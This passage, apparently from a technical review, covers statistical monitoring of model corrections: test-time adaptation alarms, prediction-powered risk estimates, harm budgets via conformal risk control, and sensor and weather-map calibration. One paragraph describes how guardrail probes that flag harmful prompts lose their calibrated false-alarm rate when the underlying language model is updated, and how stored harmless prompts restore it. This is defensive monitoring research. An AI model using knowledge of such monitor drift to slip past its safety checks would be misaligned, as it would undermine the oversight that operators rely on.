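Test-time adaptation complicates monitoring because the model changes as well as the data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025) track the average risk of the successive adapted models and compare it with the original model's risk on source data. Their monitor flags a case when the model's confidence is low. Adaptation can raise or lower confidence on all cases, so after each update they reset the confidence cut-off by running the adapted model on the same labelled source cases.

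Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, because missed errors can offset false flags. Suppose false flags made up 5% of source cases. At the new site, the monitor flags 40% of cases. False flags make up 12% of all cases and missed errors 8%, so the true error rate is 40 − 12 + 8 = 36%. The 12% and 8% are unknown without labels, but subtracting the original 5% from 40% gives a lower bound of 35%. This bound is valid as long as false flags at the new site do not exceed the original 5% plus the missed errors, here 13%.

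Under this assumption, the false-alarm guarantee holds for any shift and any adaptation method. Checking the assumption requires labels from the new setting. In the experiments, the assumption generally held for adapted models, apart from small early violations, but failed throughout for an unadapted model under severe image noise.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on photographs with severe noise. For all four, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 batches of images. It did not go off on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose gradually but stayed within the tolerance.

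The monitor also detected adaptation collapse, in which a model starts to give almost every input the same answer. The researchers caused this by using too high a learning rate with TENT, a method that adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident. After a few updates, the model put every image in the same class. The alarm went off shortly after the error rate passed the limit, even though the monitor relied on the collapsed model's confidence.

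Confidence was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer. These methods rescale the layer, which makes confidence nearly equal across images, so the monitor could not separate right answers from wrong ones and missed a severe shift. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class average gave a much better bound. Developers therefore need to test the signal with the adaptation method they plan to use.

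### Combining a few labels with many imputed ones

Even a few labels remove the need to assume that an error signal keeps working. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to impute, or fill in, the missing labels. They then use the true labels to correct the resulting bias:

estimated risk = mean imputed loss on unlabelled cases + mean of (true loss − imputed loss) on labelled cases

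Suppose the imputed loss averages 0.20 over 60 unlabelled cases, and four labelled cases give these results:

| Labelled case | True loss | Imputed loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The estimate is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The imputed labels alone would give 0.20, and the four true labels alone would give 0.50.

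The estimate is right on average however bad the imputing model is, because the model's bias affects labelled and unlabelled cases equally and cancels out. This requires both kinds of case at each step to come from the same distribution, which depends on where and when the labels are collected. The false-alarm guarantee also requires independent cases and bounded losses, but no assumption about the shift or the quality of the imputed labels.

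Good imputed labels reduce the variance of the estimate. But with one labelled case per step, the estimate can range from −1 to 2, and this wider range loosens the confidence sequence. The method therefore detects harm earlier only if the lower variance outweighs the effect of the wider range. Zhang and colleagues limit the widening by multiplying both imputed terms by a weight, which they choose from past data. With a weight of zero, the method uses only the true labels.

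They tested it with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with imputed labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

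The imputed labels shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for questions. In the image task, the unsupervised monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. In the question task, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small language model imputed the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, imputed them.

Zhang and colleagues also let the image classifier impute its own labels, using squared error on its class probabilities as the loss. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using only true labels. A model that shares the monitored model's mistakes can therefore still be useful for imputing labels, provided some true labels correct the bias.

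### Monitoring harm instead of a rise in risk

All these monitors test whether risk has risen above its source level, not whether the correction does harm. An operator could therefore respond to an alarm by switching off a correction that still helps, or get no alarm when a correction does harm.

An operator with labels can monitor the paired difference instead:

D = loss of the corrected output − loss of the base output

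D is the gain with its sign reversed, so a positive average means harm. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the average of D is above zero, or above a small tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method also works with a fixed threshold. Because the threshold here is fixed, the operator needs no estimate of source risk and can use the whole false-alarm allowance on the new site.

The bounds have to allow for negative values, because D lies between −1 and 1 if each loss lies between 0 and 1. The operator can convert D to (D + 1)/2, apply the usual bound and convert back, which doubles the margin subtracted from the average.

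Pairing can more than make up for this if the bound adapts to the variance. Suppose a corrector turns a right answer wrong in 8% of cases and a wrong answer right in 2%, raising the error rate from 20% to 26%. The variance of D is about 0.10. If the operator measured the two error rates on separate groups of cases, the difference between one loss from each group would have a variance of 0.35.

For numerical outputs, the choice of loss matters more. With squared error, D = c² − 2ce, which has no limit unless both the correction c and the needed correction e do. With absolute error, D can never be larger in size than the correction itself. If the corrector never changes a temperature by more than 2 °C, D lies between −2 and +2 °C, however wrong the base forecast is. For δ = 0.05, a valid lower bound on the average of D is then

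average of D − 3.0/(λt) − 2λ

With λ = 0.125, an average harm of 0.5 °C would trigger the alarm after about 96 independent labelled cases. A cap on the size of corrections therefore makes harm easier to monitor as well as limiting it.

The prediction-powered estimate also works for D. The operator calculates D from imputed labels on the unlabelled cases, then adds the average of true D minus imputed D on the labelled cases. With full weight on the imputed labels and one true label per step, the estimate ranges from −3 to 3, which is twice as wide as the range for a single loss.

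Monitoring D is harder without any labels. For a classifier, the corrector may break right answers and rescue wrong ones, so the operator would need a lower bound on breakages and an upper bound on rescues. Each bound would require its own assumption about the new site.

Pairing also requires both losses on the same case. This is easy for a weather forecast, because the operator can store the raw forecast and score it later. When a takeover module moves a robot's arm, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The operator would have to turn the module off in randomly chosen episodes and compare them with the rest.

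### Why an alarm rate can move

Monitors that count flags also cannot distinguish a change in the cases from a change in the detector by the flag rate alone, because either can raise the share of flagged cases.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model while keeping the probe, threshold and prompts the same. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 across all 18 main comparisons.

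An operator who saw only the flags could easily blame the users for the rise. If the detector had not changed and caught 80% of harmful prompts, the same rise would mean that about 18% of prompts had become harmful.

One way to separate the explanations is to keep a fixed set of harmless cases and run it through the detector after every update. If the alarm rate on that set changes, the detector has changed. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% by using stored harmless prompts, and no new labels, to reset the threshold.

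The operator of a sensor network can use stored readings to detect a change in the corrector's software, but not an ageing sensor, because stored readings no longer pass through the sensor. To test the sensor, the operator would have to expose it to a known concentration of the substance it measures or put it beside a reference monitor again.

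## When observations are few, clustered or late

An operator who has labels from the site itself can test whether the corrector is doing harm there without assuming how the site relates to others. But many sites have only a few dozen labels, and these may all come from one wet week or from a faulty instrument.

### How many labels reveal harm

Suppose a corrector adds 2 °C to the forecasts at a site that needs no correction on average. The correction needed, e, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The gain formula, 2ce − c², gives a daily gain of 4e − 4, which averages −4 with a standard deviation of 12. The correction does harm overall but improves the forecast on 37% of days, so a short record can easily look favourable.

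For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the operator needs

n = (2.49 × 12/4)² ≈ 56

independent labels. The factor 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842, which sets the chance of detection. For a constant correction c, the formula simplifies to

n = (2.49 × σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the correction needed and d is the distance between its average and c/2, the break-even point. Here c/2 is 1 °C, so d is also 1 °C.

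| Average correction needed (°C) | Average gain | Independent labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −12 | 7 |
| 0 | −4 | 56 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 223 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 5,565 |

Severe harm shows up quickly. Harm near the break-even point could go unnoticed for years, but its effect is small. These figures hold if the operator knows σ and runs the test once, at a time fixed in advance; continuous monitoring takes more labels.

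An operator can reasonably act before the test is conclusive. In an earlier example, the corrections that sites needed had a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, so adding 2 °C everywhere harmed 31% of sites. If the new site comes from the same population, this prior information counts as much as σ²/τ² = 9/4 = 2.25 labels, each equal to 2 °C. Three real labels that average zero then lower the best estimate of the site's need to (2.25 × 2 + 3 × 0)/5.25 = 0.86 °C. This is below the break-even point, so the expected gain from the correction is already slightly negative. Three labels are still a weak basis for a decision, because they would lead to the same conclusion 16% of the time at a site that needed the full 2 °C.

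### Labels that resemble each other

Weather comes in spells, so a correction that does harm today will probably do harm tomorrow. Suppose the gains on successive days have a correlation of 0.8, which falls to 0.64 after two days, 0.51 after three and so on. The operator then needs more labels by a factor of

(1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9

or about 500 days instead of 56. More frequent measurements barely shorten the wait:

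| One label every | Labels needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 12,000 | 499 |
| Day | 501 | 501 |
| 5 days | 110 | 550 |
| 10 days | 70 | 700 |

An operator who pays for each label should therefore spread them out. Measuring every fifth day takes 10% longer than measuring daily, but needs less than a quarter as many labels.

Ignoring the correlation between days causes more false alarms. If the operator treats 56 consecutive days as independent at a site where the average gain is zero, the test will falsely indicate harm about 28% of the time instead of 5%.

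Nearby stations also provide overlapping information. If the average gains at any two stations in a city have a correlation of 0.5, ten stations there provide as much information about the wider region as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent ones. Adding more stations in the city can never raise this number above 2.

### Where the stations stand

Suppose 90 of a network's 100 stations are in towns, where the correction has an average gain of 4, and 10 are in remote country, where the average gain is −4. The average gain across stations is 3.2, but if remote country makes up 70% of the area, the average gain over the whole area is −1.6. An operator can find this by weighting each station by the area it represents, but only if some stations are in remote country.

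Regulators choose monitoring sites for purposes that include measuring the highest concentrations, population exposure, the impact of pollution sources and background levels, according to *Reliable data from low cost ozone sensors in a hierarchical network* (Miskell, Alberti and colleagues, 2019). All ten regulatory stations in its Los Angeles study served to measure either the highest concentrations or population exposure, and only one also measured background levels.

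#### A benefit that reversed with distance

In *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far from a weather station its readings still improve a weather map. The base output was ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather with grid cells about 30 km wide. They used readings from 8,294 US stations to improve ERA5's wind, temperature and dewpoint (a measure of humidity), then scored the results at 1,778 withheld stations. In a sparse version, they used 700 stations and withheld 150.

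They compared two main approaches. 3D-Var, a classical method, starts from the ERA5 map for the hour and adjusts it towards the readings. Generative methods start from random noise and use a network trained on past ERA5 maps to turn it into plausible weather, while steering it towards the readings. Generative methods are not strictly correctors, because they never receive the ERA5 map for that hour, but an operator can treat the difference between that map and the generated one as the correction. The table shows the average reduction in RMSE relative to ERA5. The simplified version of Flow Guidance, a generative method, directly adjusts only the grid cells nearest each station.

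| Method | Stations used | At those stations | At withheld stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Var | 8,294 | 49.7% | 33.3% |
| Flow Guidance | 8,294 | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| 3D-Var | 700 | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| Flow Guidance | 700 | 69.8% | 21.7% |
| Flow Guidance, simplified | 700 | 80.1% | 7.6% |

With fewer stations, Flow Guidance fitted the readings it used more closely but did worse everywhere else, because an isolated station has no neighbours whose readings would conflict with a bad fit. The simplified version had the best fit, yet its temperature errors at withheld stations were 8.8% larger than ERA5's. An operator with few observations therefore cannot judge a correction by how well it matches them.

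In the sparse version, the generative methods' temperature and dewpoint estimates became less accurate than ERA5 when the average distance to the five nearest stations used exceeded about 150 km. Their wind estimates remained more accurate than ERA5 past 200 km. 3D-Var's benefit shrank to about zero but did not reverse, because it leaves the ERA5 map almost unchanged where there are no readings. The generative methods do not fall back on ERA5 in this way, so the weather they produce far from stations is plausible but may not match the actual conditions at that hour.

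The average over withheld stations did not show this reversal, since Flow Guidance still lowered the temperature error by 13% overall. But half of all locations in the contiguous United States were more than 142 km from their five nearest stations in the sparse network, so temperature estimates could have been worse than ERA5 over a large part of the map. The exact distance at which the reversal occurs is uncertain because the sparse version had only 150 withheld stations across all distances.

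#### When the stated uncertainty stops helping

Sparse inputs can also make a corrector's estimate of its own error unreliable. In a student project at ETH Zurich, *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling*, Passos (2026) trained a neural network to turn a coarse temperature grid over Switzerland into a map with 1 km detail, then removed grid points at random without retraining the network. Skill is the proportional improvement in the continuous ranked probability score over simple interpolation, so a negative value means interpolation did better.

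| Grid points supplied | Mean absolute error (°C) | Skill | Correlation of stated uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,769 (all) | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 885 | 1.36 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 442 | 1.51 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 177 | 2.27 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 120 | 2.77 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 4.93 | −0.90 | 0.11 |

Skill turned negative between 177 and 120 points. At 177 points, the network was still useful, but its stated uncertainty was already unrelated to the error. An operator who relied on that uncertainty to find bad forecasts would have had no warning when fewer points made the network harmful. Judging by the scores, the interpolation always used the full grid, so the comparison became less fair as Passos removed points. A network trained on sparse inputs might also perform better.

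When Passos supplied readings at up to 176 station locations instead of grid points, skill was negative at every density and the map was about 2 °C too warm. Passos attributes this to the stations being mostly in valleys. But 177 random grid points also made the map 1 °C too warm, so station placement may explain only about half of the bias.

### Labels that arrive late

In the hospital task described earlier, a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The hospital can label a death immediately but can confirm survival only after 14 days. Suppose a corrector raises the predicted risk for 100 new patients, and 8 of them die within 14 days, 5 in the first week. After a week, the only labels available are those five deaths, so raising the risk appears to have been right every time.

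The hospital can remove this bias by waiting until all 100 patients have reached day 14. The result then covers only cases that are at least two weeks old, so it can't show harm that began last week. If the developers have updated the corrector in the meantime, the labels only measure how the old version performed. The operator therefore needs to store the base output, the correction and the version number with each case.

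### Labels with errors of their own

Random errors in a reference instrument make harm slower to detect. In the temperature example, an instrument with an independent random error of 3 °C doubles the variance of the measured gains, so the operator needs 112 independent labels instead of 56.

A constant error in the direction of the correction is worse, because it hides harm no matter how many labels the operator collects, as with the biased satellite described earlier. If the instrument reads 1 °C too high, the measured gain averages zero instead of −4.

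Readings borrowed from another place can introduce the same kind of error. Miskell and colleagues compared about 65 cheap ozone sensors with "proxies", usually the nearest regulatory station. If a sensor's readings over three days differed too much from the proxy's, and kept doing so for more than five days, they rescaled the sensor's readings to match the proxy's average and spread. They checked the results using ten sensors that stood beside regulatory instruments. Over seven months, the correction kept the average absolute error between 2 and 8 parts per billion (ppb), while the uncorrected error grew to between 6 and 16 ppb.

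At Redlands, however, ozone did not fall as low as at the proxy station in San Bernardino. The Redlands sensor agreed well with the regulatory instrument beside it, but all three of the system's alarms went off almost immediately. The resulting correction removed a real difference between the two places and so increased the average error, although the corrected data still captured the high concentrations. Without the instrument at Redlands, the alarms would have looked like evidence of a faulty sensor.

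### Labels collected only after an alarm

In the earlier alarm example, the corrector harmed 10% of all sites but 25% of those where the alarm went off. An operator who sends reference monitors only to those sites will therefore overstate the network's rate of harm. With 1,000 sites, the operator checks 240 and finds 60 harmed. The other 40 harmed sites raised no alarm and go unchecked, so the operator cannot tell how often the alarm misses harm.

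To fix this, the operator can also check a random tenth of the 760 sites without an alarm and count each of them ten times. About four of these 76 sites will turn out to be harmed, which gives an estimate of 40 and a correct total of 100. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four cases, but it is right on average.

At a single site, an alarm may go off during unusual weather. If that weather persists, labels collected right afterwards overrepresent it. Labels that triggered the alarm also tend to exaggerate the harm. In the temperature example, the true average loss from the correction is 4, but with ten independent labels the test reports harm only when the measured average exceeds 6.2. The operator can avoid this exaggeration by estimating the size of the harm from new labels.

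### A travelling reference sensor

Moving one reference instrument between sites costs less than installing one at each. Miskell and colleagues tested a cheap version of this idea, using an ordinary ozone sensor as a "buddy". They calibrated the buddy at a regulatory station, placed it beside the sensor they wanted to check, then returned it to the station to recheck its calibration. At three sites without regulatory instruments, the two sensors agreed to within 10 ppb, and the move did not affect the buddy's calibration. This check would catch a badly faulty sensor but could miss an offset of 5 ppb, the researchers' own alarm limit. Four of the researchers had ties to the sensor's manufacturer.

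The timing of visits matters as much as their length. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, seven consecutive days beside a sensor provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent days. Seven one-day visits spread over the year provide almost as much as seven independent days and also cover different seasons.

In Kampala, motorbike taxis carry cheap particle sensors past fixed ones, and each encounter usually lasts less than 90 minutes. *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (Smith, Ross and colleagues, 2022) uses these encounters to pass calibration from a reference instrument across the city. Its method allows for drift in each sensor's calibration over time and combines all the encounters, whereas an older method follows a single chain of encounters back to the reference.

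The researchers first tested both methods on the city's second reference instrument, hiding its reference status and multiplying its readings by a factor that rose from 1 to 1.83 over 69 days. They then tested both methods on a real low-cost sensor beside it. The table gives the mean absolute error in µg/m³.

| | Artificial drift | Real cheap sensor |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.7 | 15.1 |
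| Single chain | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| All encounters | 5.5 | 14.9 |

The new method removed more than half of the error caused by the artificial drift but almost none of the real sensor's error. That sensor was new and read only about 6% too low, so there was little drift to correct. The older method made the real sensor's readings slightly worse.

A travelling sensor also cannot reveal an error that it shares with the sensor it is placed beside. Smith and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood where smoke from burning tyres makes every cheap sensor read too low. The sensors would agree, and only a reference instrument in the neighbourhood would show the problem. Similarly, two PurpleAir sensors side by side in a dust storm would both read far too low.

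### Observations aimed at the doubtful claim

When labels are scarce, an operator can collect them where they are most likely to change the conclusion. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated search for the best settings of an experiment with five adjustable inputs. After 332 noisy observations, the learning system ranked a broad region, A, above a narrow and remote one, B, although B's true average was higher (about 0.73, compared with about 0.67 in A). The researchers then added a few observations and retrained the system. The table shows how many of 19 wrong rankings this corrected.

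| Observations added | Random locations | Near B | At or very near B's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Random observations probably failed because they rarely fall near a narrow region. For example, a region that spans a fifth of the range of each of five inputs fills only 0.03% of the space. In a matched simulation where A really was better, none of the added observations reversed the correct ranking.

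The experiment favoured aimed observations. The researchers already knew which two regions to compare, included only runs that had reached the wrong answer, and added observations without noise. The new observations settled one question, but the system's predictions elsewhere did not improve to the same extent.

An operator might doubt that the PurpleAir correction formula works in dust. If 1% of hours at a site are dusty, 100 hours sampled independently at random have a 37% chance of including no dusty ones. The operator could instead bring a reference monitor to the site when forecasters expect a dust storm. These labels would show whether the correction does harm in dust, but the operator would have to weight them by how often dust occurs to estimate the average gain over a year.

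### Sites with no observations

An operator with no observations from a site can still consider what share of comparable withheld sites the correction harmed, and the most harm that corrections of this size could do. Good scores at the nearest stations are weaker evidence than they seem.

In one hour that Huang and colleagues examined, for example, ERA5 overestimated the west-to-east wind at all 64 withheld stations in the Great Lakes region, with an RMSE of 5.1 m/s. Flow Guidance reduced the RMSE to 2.4 m/s and 3D-Var reduced it to 2.8 m/s. Flow Guidance also appeared to extend its correction across the open water, while 3D-Var's correction weakened with distance from the shore. There were no stations on the lakes, so the researchers could not check which method was more accurate there. Flow Guidance's lower error on land is evidence that it is also more accurate over the lakes only if ERA5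 makes similar errors over land and water.

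## Limiting or withholding the correction

An operator who doubts a correction can cap its size, apply only a fraction of it, or use a gate that applies it in some cases and keeps the base output in others. The table shows the absolute error, in µg/m³, that remains after each response in the two invented PurpleAir hours used earlier. The formula lowered the reading by 48 µg/m³ in the smoke hour and by 6 µg/m³ in the dust hour.

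| Response | Smoke | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48 | 39 |
| Full correction | 0 | 45 |
| Correction capped at 5 | 43 | 44 |
| Half the correction | 24 | 42 |
| Gate that recognises dust | 0 | 39 |
| Gate that mistakes each for the other | 48 | 45 |

The cap does badly here because the harmful correction is much smaller than the helpful one. The gate gives the best result if it distinguishes smoke from dust and the worst if it confuses them. This kind of confusion occurred with Xun's gate, which fired only in worlds that needed no correction.

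### Capping

A cap of B replaces any correction above B with B and any correction below −B with −B. By the earlier bound, the RMSE and the mean absolute error at any site can then each rise by at most B. At the station in Trotta's data with invalid weather inputs, a cap of 1.2 mm per day would have kept the mean absolute error to 2.3 mm or less, instead of 22.7 mm, while leaving about 95% of the corrections in the validation data unchanged.

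Efron and Morris used the same idea in the early 1970s to protect unusual cases from James–Stein shrinkage. Their limited-translation estimators use the James–Stein estimate but move no more than a set distance from the raw measurement. In the baseball data, a limit of 0.050 would have stopped Clemente's estimate at 0.350 instead of 0.290, much closer to his later average of 0.346. The limit would not have helped Swoboda or Rodriguez, whose harmful corrections were only 0.015 and 0.032, and it would have under-corrected any player whose estimate needed to move more than 0.050.

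A cap limits the size of the harm but not how often it occurs, and it can even turn a site that the correction helps into one that it harms. Suppose that on one day in ten a forecast needs a correction of +10 °C and gets it. On the other nine days it needs −1 °C and gets +1 °C. The average gain in squared error is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 3 = 7.3. A cap of 1 °C reduces the gain on the tenth day from 100 to 19 and leaves the other days unchanged, so the average becomes −0.8.

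### Shrinking

Shrinking multiplies every correction by a fraction t between 0 and 1. The new output lies on the straight line between the base output and the fully corrected one. For any convex loss L, such as squared or absolute error, this means

L(f + tc) ≤ (1 − t) L(f) + t L(f + c)

Subtracting L(f) from both sides shows that the rise in loss is at most t times the rise under the full correction. The inequality also holds for averages, so at a site where the full correction raises the average loss, applying half of it raises that loss by at most half as much.

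Applying only a fraction of the correction may still do some harm. If the corrector adds 2 °C at a site that needs −3 °C, half the correction still raises the error from 3 to 4 °C. No positive fraction helps there, because the correction has the wrong sign. At a site that needs +0.8 °C, the full correction raises the error from 0.8 to 1.2 °C, but half of it lowers the error to 0.2 °C. Under squared error, a small enough fraction helps any site where the product of the full correction and the correction needed is positive on average.

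The next table again covers the sites whose needed corrections have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column shows the average rise in squared error over all sites, counting sites that the correction helped as zero.

| Fraction of the correction applied | Average gain | Harmed share | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 31% | 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 23% | 0.52 |
| 1/4 | 1.75 | 19% | 0.21 |

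Halving the correction keeps three quarters of the gain and removes two thirds of the harm. The share of sites harmed falls much more slowly than the total harm, and it never drops below 16%, because 16% of sites need a negative correction.

Shrinking a correction makes sense only when applying part of it is meaningful. A robot arm that completes half of a takeover may end up in a worse position than either policy would have left it in. Similarly, blending two sets of class probabilities does not guarantee a proportionate reduction in wrong answers, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

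### A constant fraction or a contextual one

Developers can apply the same fraction of the correction everywhere or let a model choose the fraction case by case. Wu, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Selective Transfer Learning for Groundwater Level Anomaly Forecasting*, compared both approaches at 457 wells in the Netherlands. They trained two neural networks of the same design to forecast groundwater three months ahead, one only on data from the Dutch wells and the other first on simulated European data. An operator can treat the first network as the base model and the difference between the two forecasts as the correction, although the second network is not strictly a corrector.

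The constant blend uses one fraction for all wells, chosen to minimise squared error in a calibration period. The contextual gate uses 47 inputs, such as recent groundwater levels, the season and pumping, to choose a fraction for each forecast. Wu and colleagues trained everything with five random seeds. A well counts as harmed if its RMSE is higher than without transfer.

| Policy | Harmed wells, mean of five seeds | Range | Mean RMSE, all wells |
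|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | None | None | 2.169 |
| Full transfer | 37.9% | 18.4–51.9% | 2.167 |
| Contextual gate | 26.1% | 10.7–35.4% | 2.153 |
| Constant blend | 9.8% | 0–27.1% | 2.166 |

The constant blend harmed few wells on average partly because its fitted fraction was zero for three of the seeds, so it made no correction and harmed no wells. For the other two seeds, the fractions were 0.26 and 0.57, and the blend harmed 22% and 27% of wells. For the seed with the larger fraction, the contextual gate harmed two fewer wells than the blend. The study therefore supports withholding a correction that shows no benefit in calibration, but it is weaker evidence that a constant fraction is safer than a contextual one.

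The contextual gate had lower error than full transfer at 98% of the wells that full transfer harmed. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not show that context helps, because applying any constant fraction of the correction below 1 lowers the error at every harmed well. The gate can also harm wells that full transfer helped, because its fraction varies from month to month. It harmed between one and nine such wells for four of the five seeds.

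Some of the measured harm is probably due to chance. The typical well had only 33 test forecasts, and the researchers counted any rise in RMSE as harm. Full transfer harmed between 84 and 237 wells per seed, but it harmed only three wells under all five seeds, about as many as we would expect if each seed had harmed wells at random at the measured rates. A fixed list of vulnerable wells would therefore have offered little protection. All 457 wells had supplied training data, so the percentages do not estimate harm at new wells.

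### GUARD

GUARD, a gated system from Pham and colleagues, leaves a classifier frozen, prepares a candidate correction for each case and then decides whether to apply it.

#### The part of the error that a correction can remove

Suppose a classifier that has lost some of its inputs gives a patient a 90% chance of being ill. Among patients with the same remaining inputs, 70% are ill, so 70% is the best possible prediction. The difference of 20 percentage points is called the Bayes gap. Under squared error, the classifier's average loss on these patients is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and the best prediction's is 0.21, so a corrector can reduce the loss by at most 0.04.

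In another group, half of the patients are ill and the classifier predicts a 50% chance of illness. The loss is again 0.25, but a corrector with the same inputs cannot reduce it. For numerical outputs, the equivalent of the gap is the average correction needed, e, among cases with the same inputs. If that average is zero, no correction based on those inputs can reduce the expected squared error.

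Pham and colleagues tested this on 12 versions of an artificial task, each with a base accuracy of about 65%. The improvement from correction correlated at 0.99 with the average squared gap. There was no improvement when the errors came from ambiguous inputs, and an improvement of 11 percentage points when they came from systematic bias. A high error rate alone is therefore a poor reason to apply a correction.

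#### The score and the threshold

GUARD estimates the best prediction from the labels of similar past cases. A logistic regression then scores each candidate correction by how likely it is to reduce the loss. Its five inputs are the classifier's confidence, the spread of the classifier's probabilities, the confidence of the estimate, whether the classifier's prediction and the estimate have the same top class, and the distance between them.

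The gate applies a correction if its score is above a threshold. GUARD sets the threshold by a method called conformal risk control, using labelled cases that played no part in fitting the corrector or the score:

1. Mark a correction as harmful if it raises the loss by more than a tolerance, here 0.05.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful corrections that the gate would apply among the n calibration cases. Call this number k.
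3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the harm budget.

With 719 calibration cases and a 20% budget, k can be at most 143. If no threshold qualifies, the gate never applies a correction.

If we also knew the label of the next case, we could choose the lowest threshold at which the gate harms at most a share α of all n + 1 cases. The actual threshold is at least as high, because the added 1 counts the next case as harmed. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the gate harms it is at most α.

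The limit holds for any score, even a random one, though a poor score reduces the gain. It applies to the probability, across all cases, that a correction is both applied and harmful. If the gate applies corrections in only 20% of cases, all of them could be harmful without exceeding a 20% budget. The limit does not restrict the size of each harmful change, so an operator may want to cap that as well.

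#### Results on nine model–dataset pairs

Pham and colleagues tested nine pairings of a frozen model with a dataset, grouped into seven benchmarks. In each, they removed part of the input, such as some ECG leads or the sound from a video. The table compares blanket correction with GUARD at a budget of 20%. Harm is the share of all cases in which an applied correction raised the loss by more than the tolerance.

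| Task | Accuracy gain in points, blanket | Accuracy gain in points, GUARD | Harm, blanket | Harm, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video | 6.7 | 5.1 | 33% | 11% |
| Emotion in conversation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 32% | 9% |
| Activity from worn sensors | 18.3 | 17.8 | 28% | 17% |
| Events in video | 8.4 | 8.4 | 30% | 18% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 9.2 | 9.2 | 13% | 7% |
| Heart conditions from ECGs | 17.0 | 16.5 | 24% | 15% |
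| Drug–protein binding | 8.5 | 8.4 | 28% | 15% |

Compared with blanket correction, the gate avoided many harmful changes and lost little accuracy. Part of the reduction in harmful changes came from an extra step that raises the threshold further to drop corrections with little expected benefit. When a random score replaced the learned one in the same procedure, harm on the video-events task was similar, but the gain fell from 8.4 to 5.2 points.

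A harm budget does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. With only 60 labels for the whole system, accuracy on the sentiment task fell by 1.2 points even though harm stayed at 6.5%. GUARD needs fewer new labels if it can retrieve similar cases from existing labelled data. On the ECG task, 40 labels from the deployment condition, half for fitting and half for calibration, preserved 78% of the full gain.

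The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed the budget. Another method, Learn-then-Test, gives a limit that holds with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set. It reduced harm on all seven benchmarks and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy when labels were plentiful. With 40 labels on the ECG task, however, it gained 5.6 points, compared with 12.8 for GUARD.

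A single threshold can also leave one group with more harm than the overall figure suggests. When Pham and colleagues mixed different patterns of missing inputs in the emotion task, one threshold kept overall harm to 17%, but harm for the worst pattern reached 29%. Setting a separate threshold for each pattern lowered the worst figure to 19% or less. However, this requires labels from every pattern, which are not available in an unseen setting.

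### A harm budget for new settings

In most of these benchmarks, calibration and test cases came from the same population of patients, recordings or molecules, so the guarantee does not extend to a new site.

The rule covers a new setting only if the operator counts settings instead of cases and the new setting is exchangeable with the withheld ones. Here n is the number of withheld settings, and k is the number of those where the gated output is worse, on average, than the base output. With no harmed settings (k = 0), the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so an α of 5% requires at least 19 withheld settings.

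| Harm budget | Settings needed if none harmed | If one harmed | If two harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 299 |

Denver's five monitored locations could not support a budget below 1/6 (about 17%). The 53 withheld wind stations in Lakatos could support a 5% budget if the gated forecast was worse than the raw one at no more than one station.

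If developers repeatedly drew 19 settings, calibrated a gate on them and deployed it at one more, the gate would do harm in at most 5% of those deployments. But the evidence about any single gate is weaker. If a gate harmed none of its 19 settings, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper limit of 14.6% on the true share of settings that gate would harm.

### A certificate from physical laws

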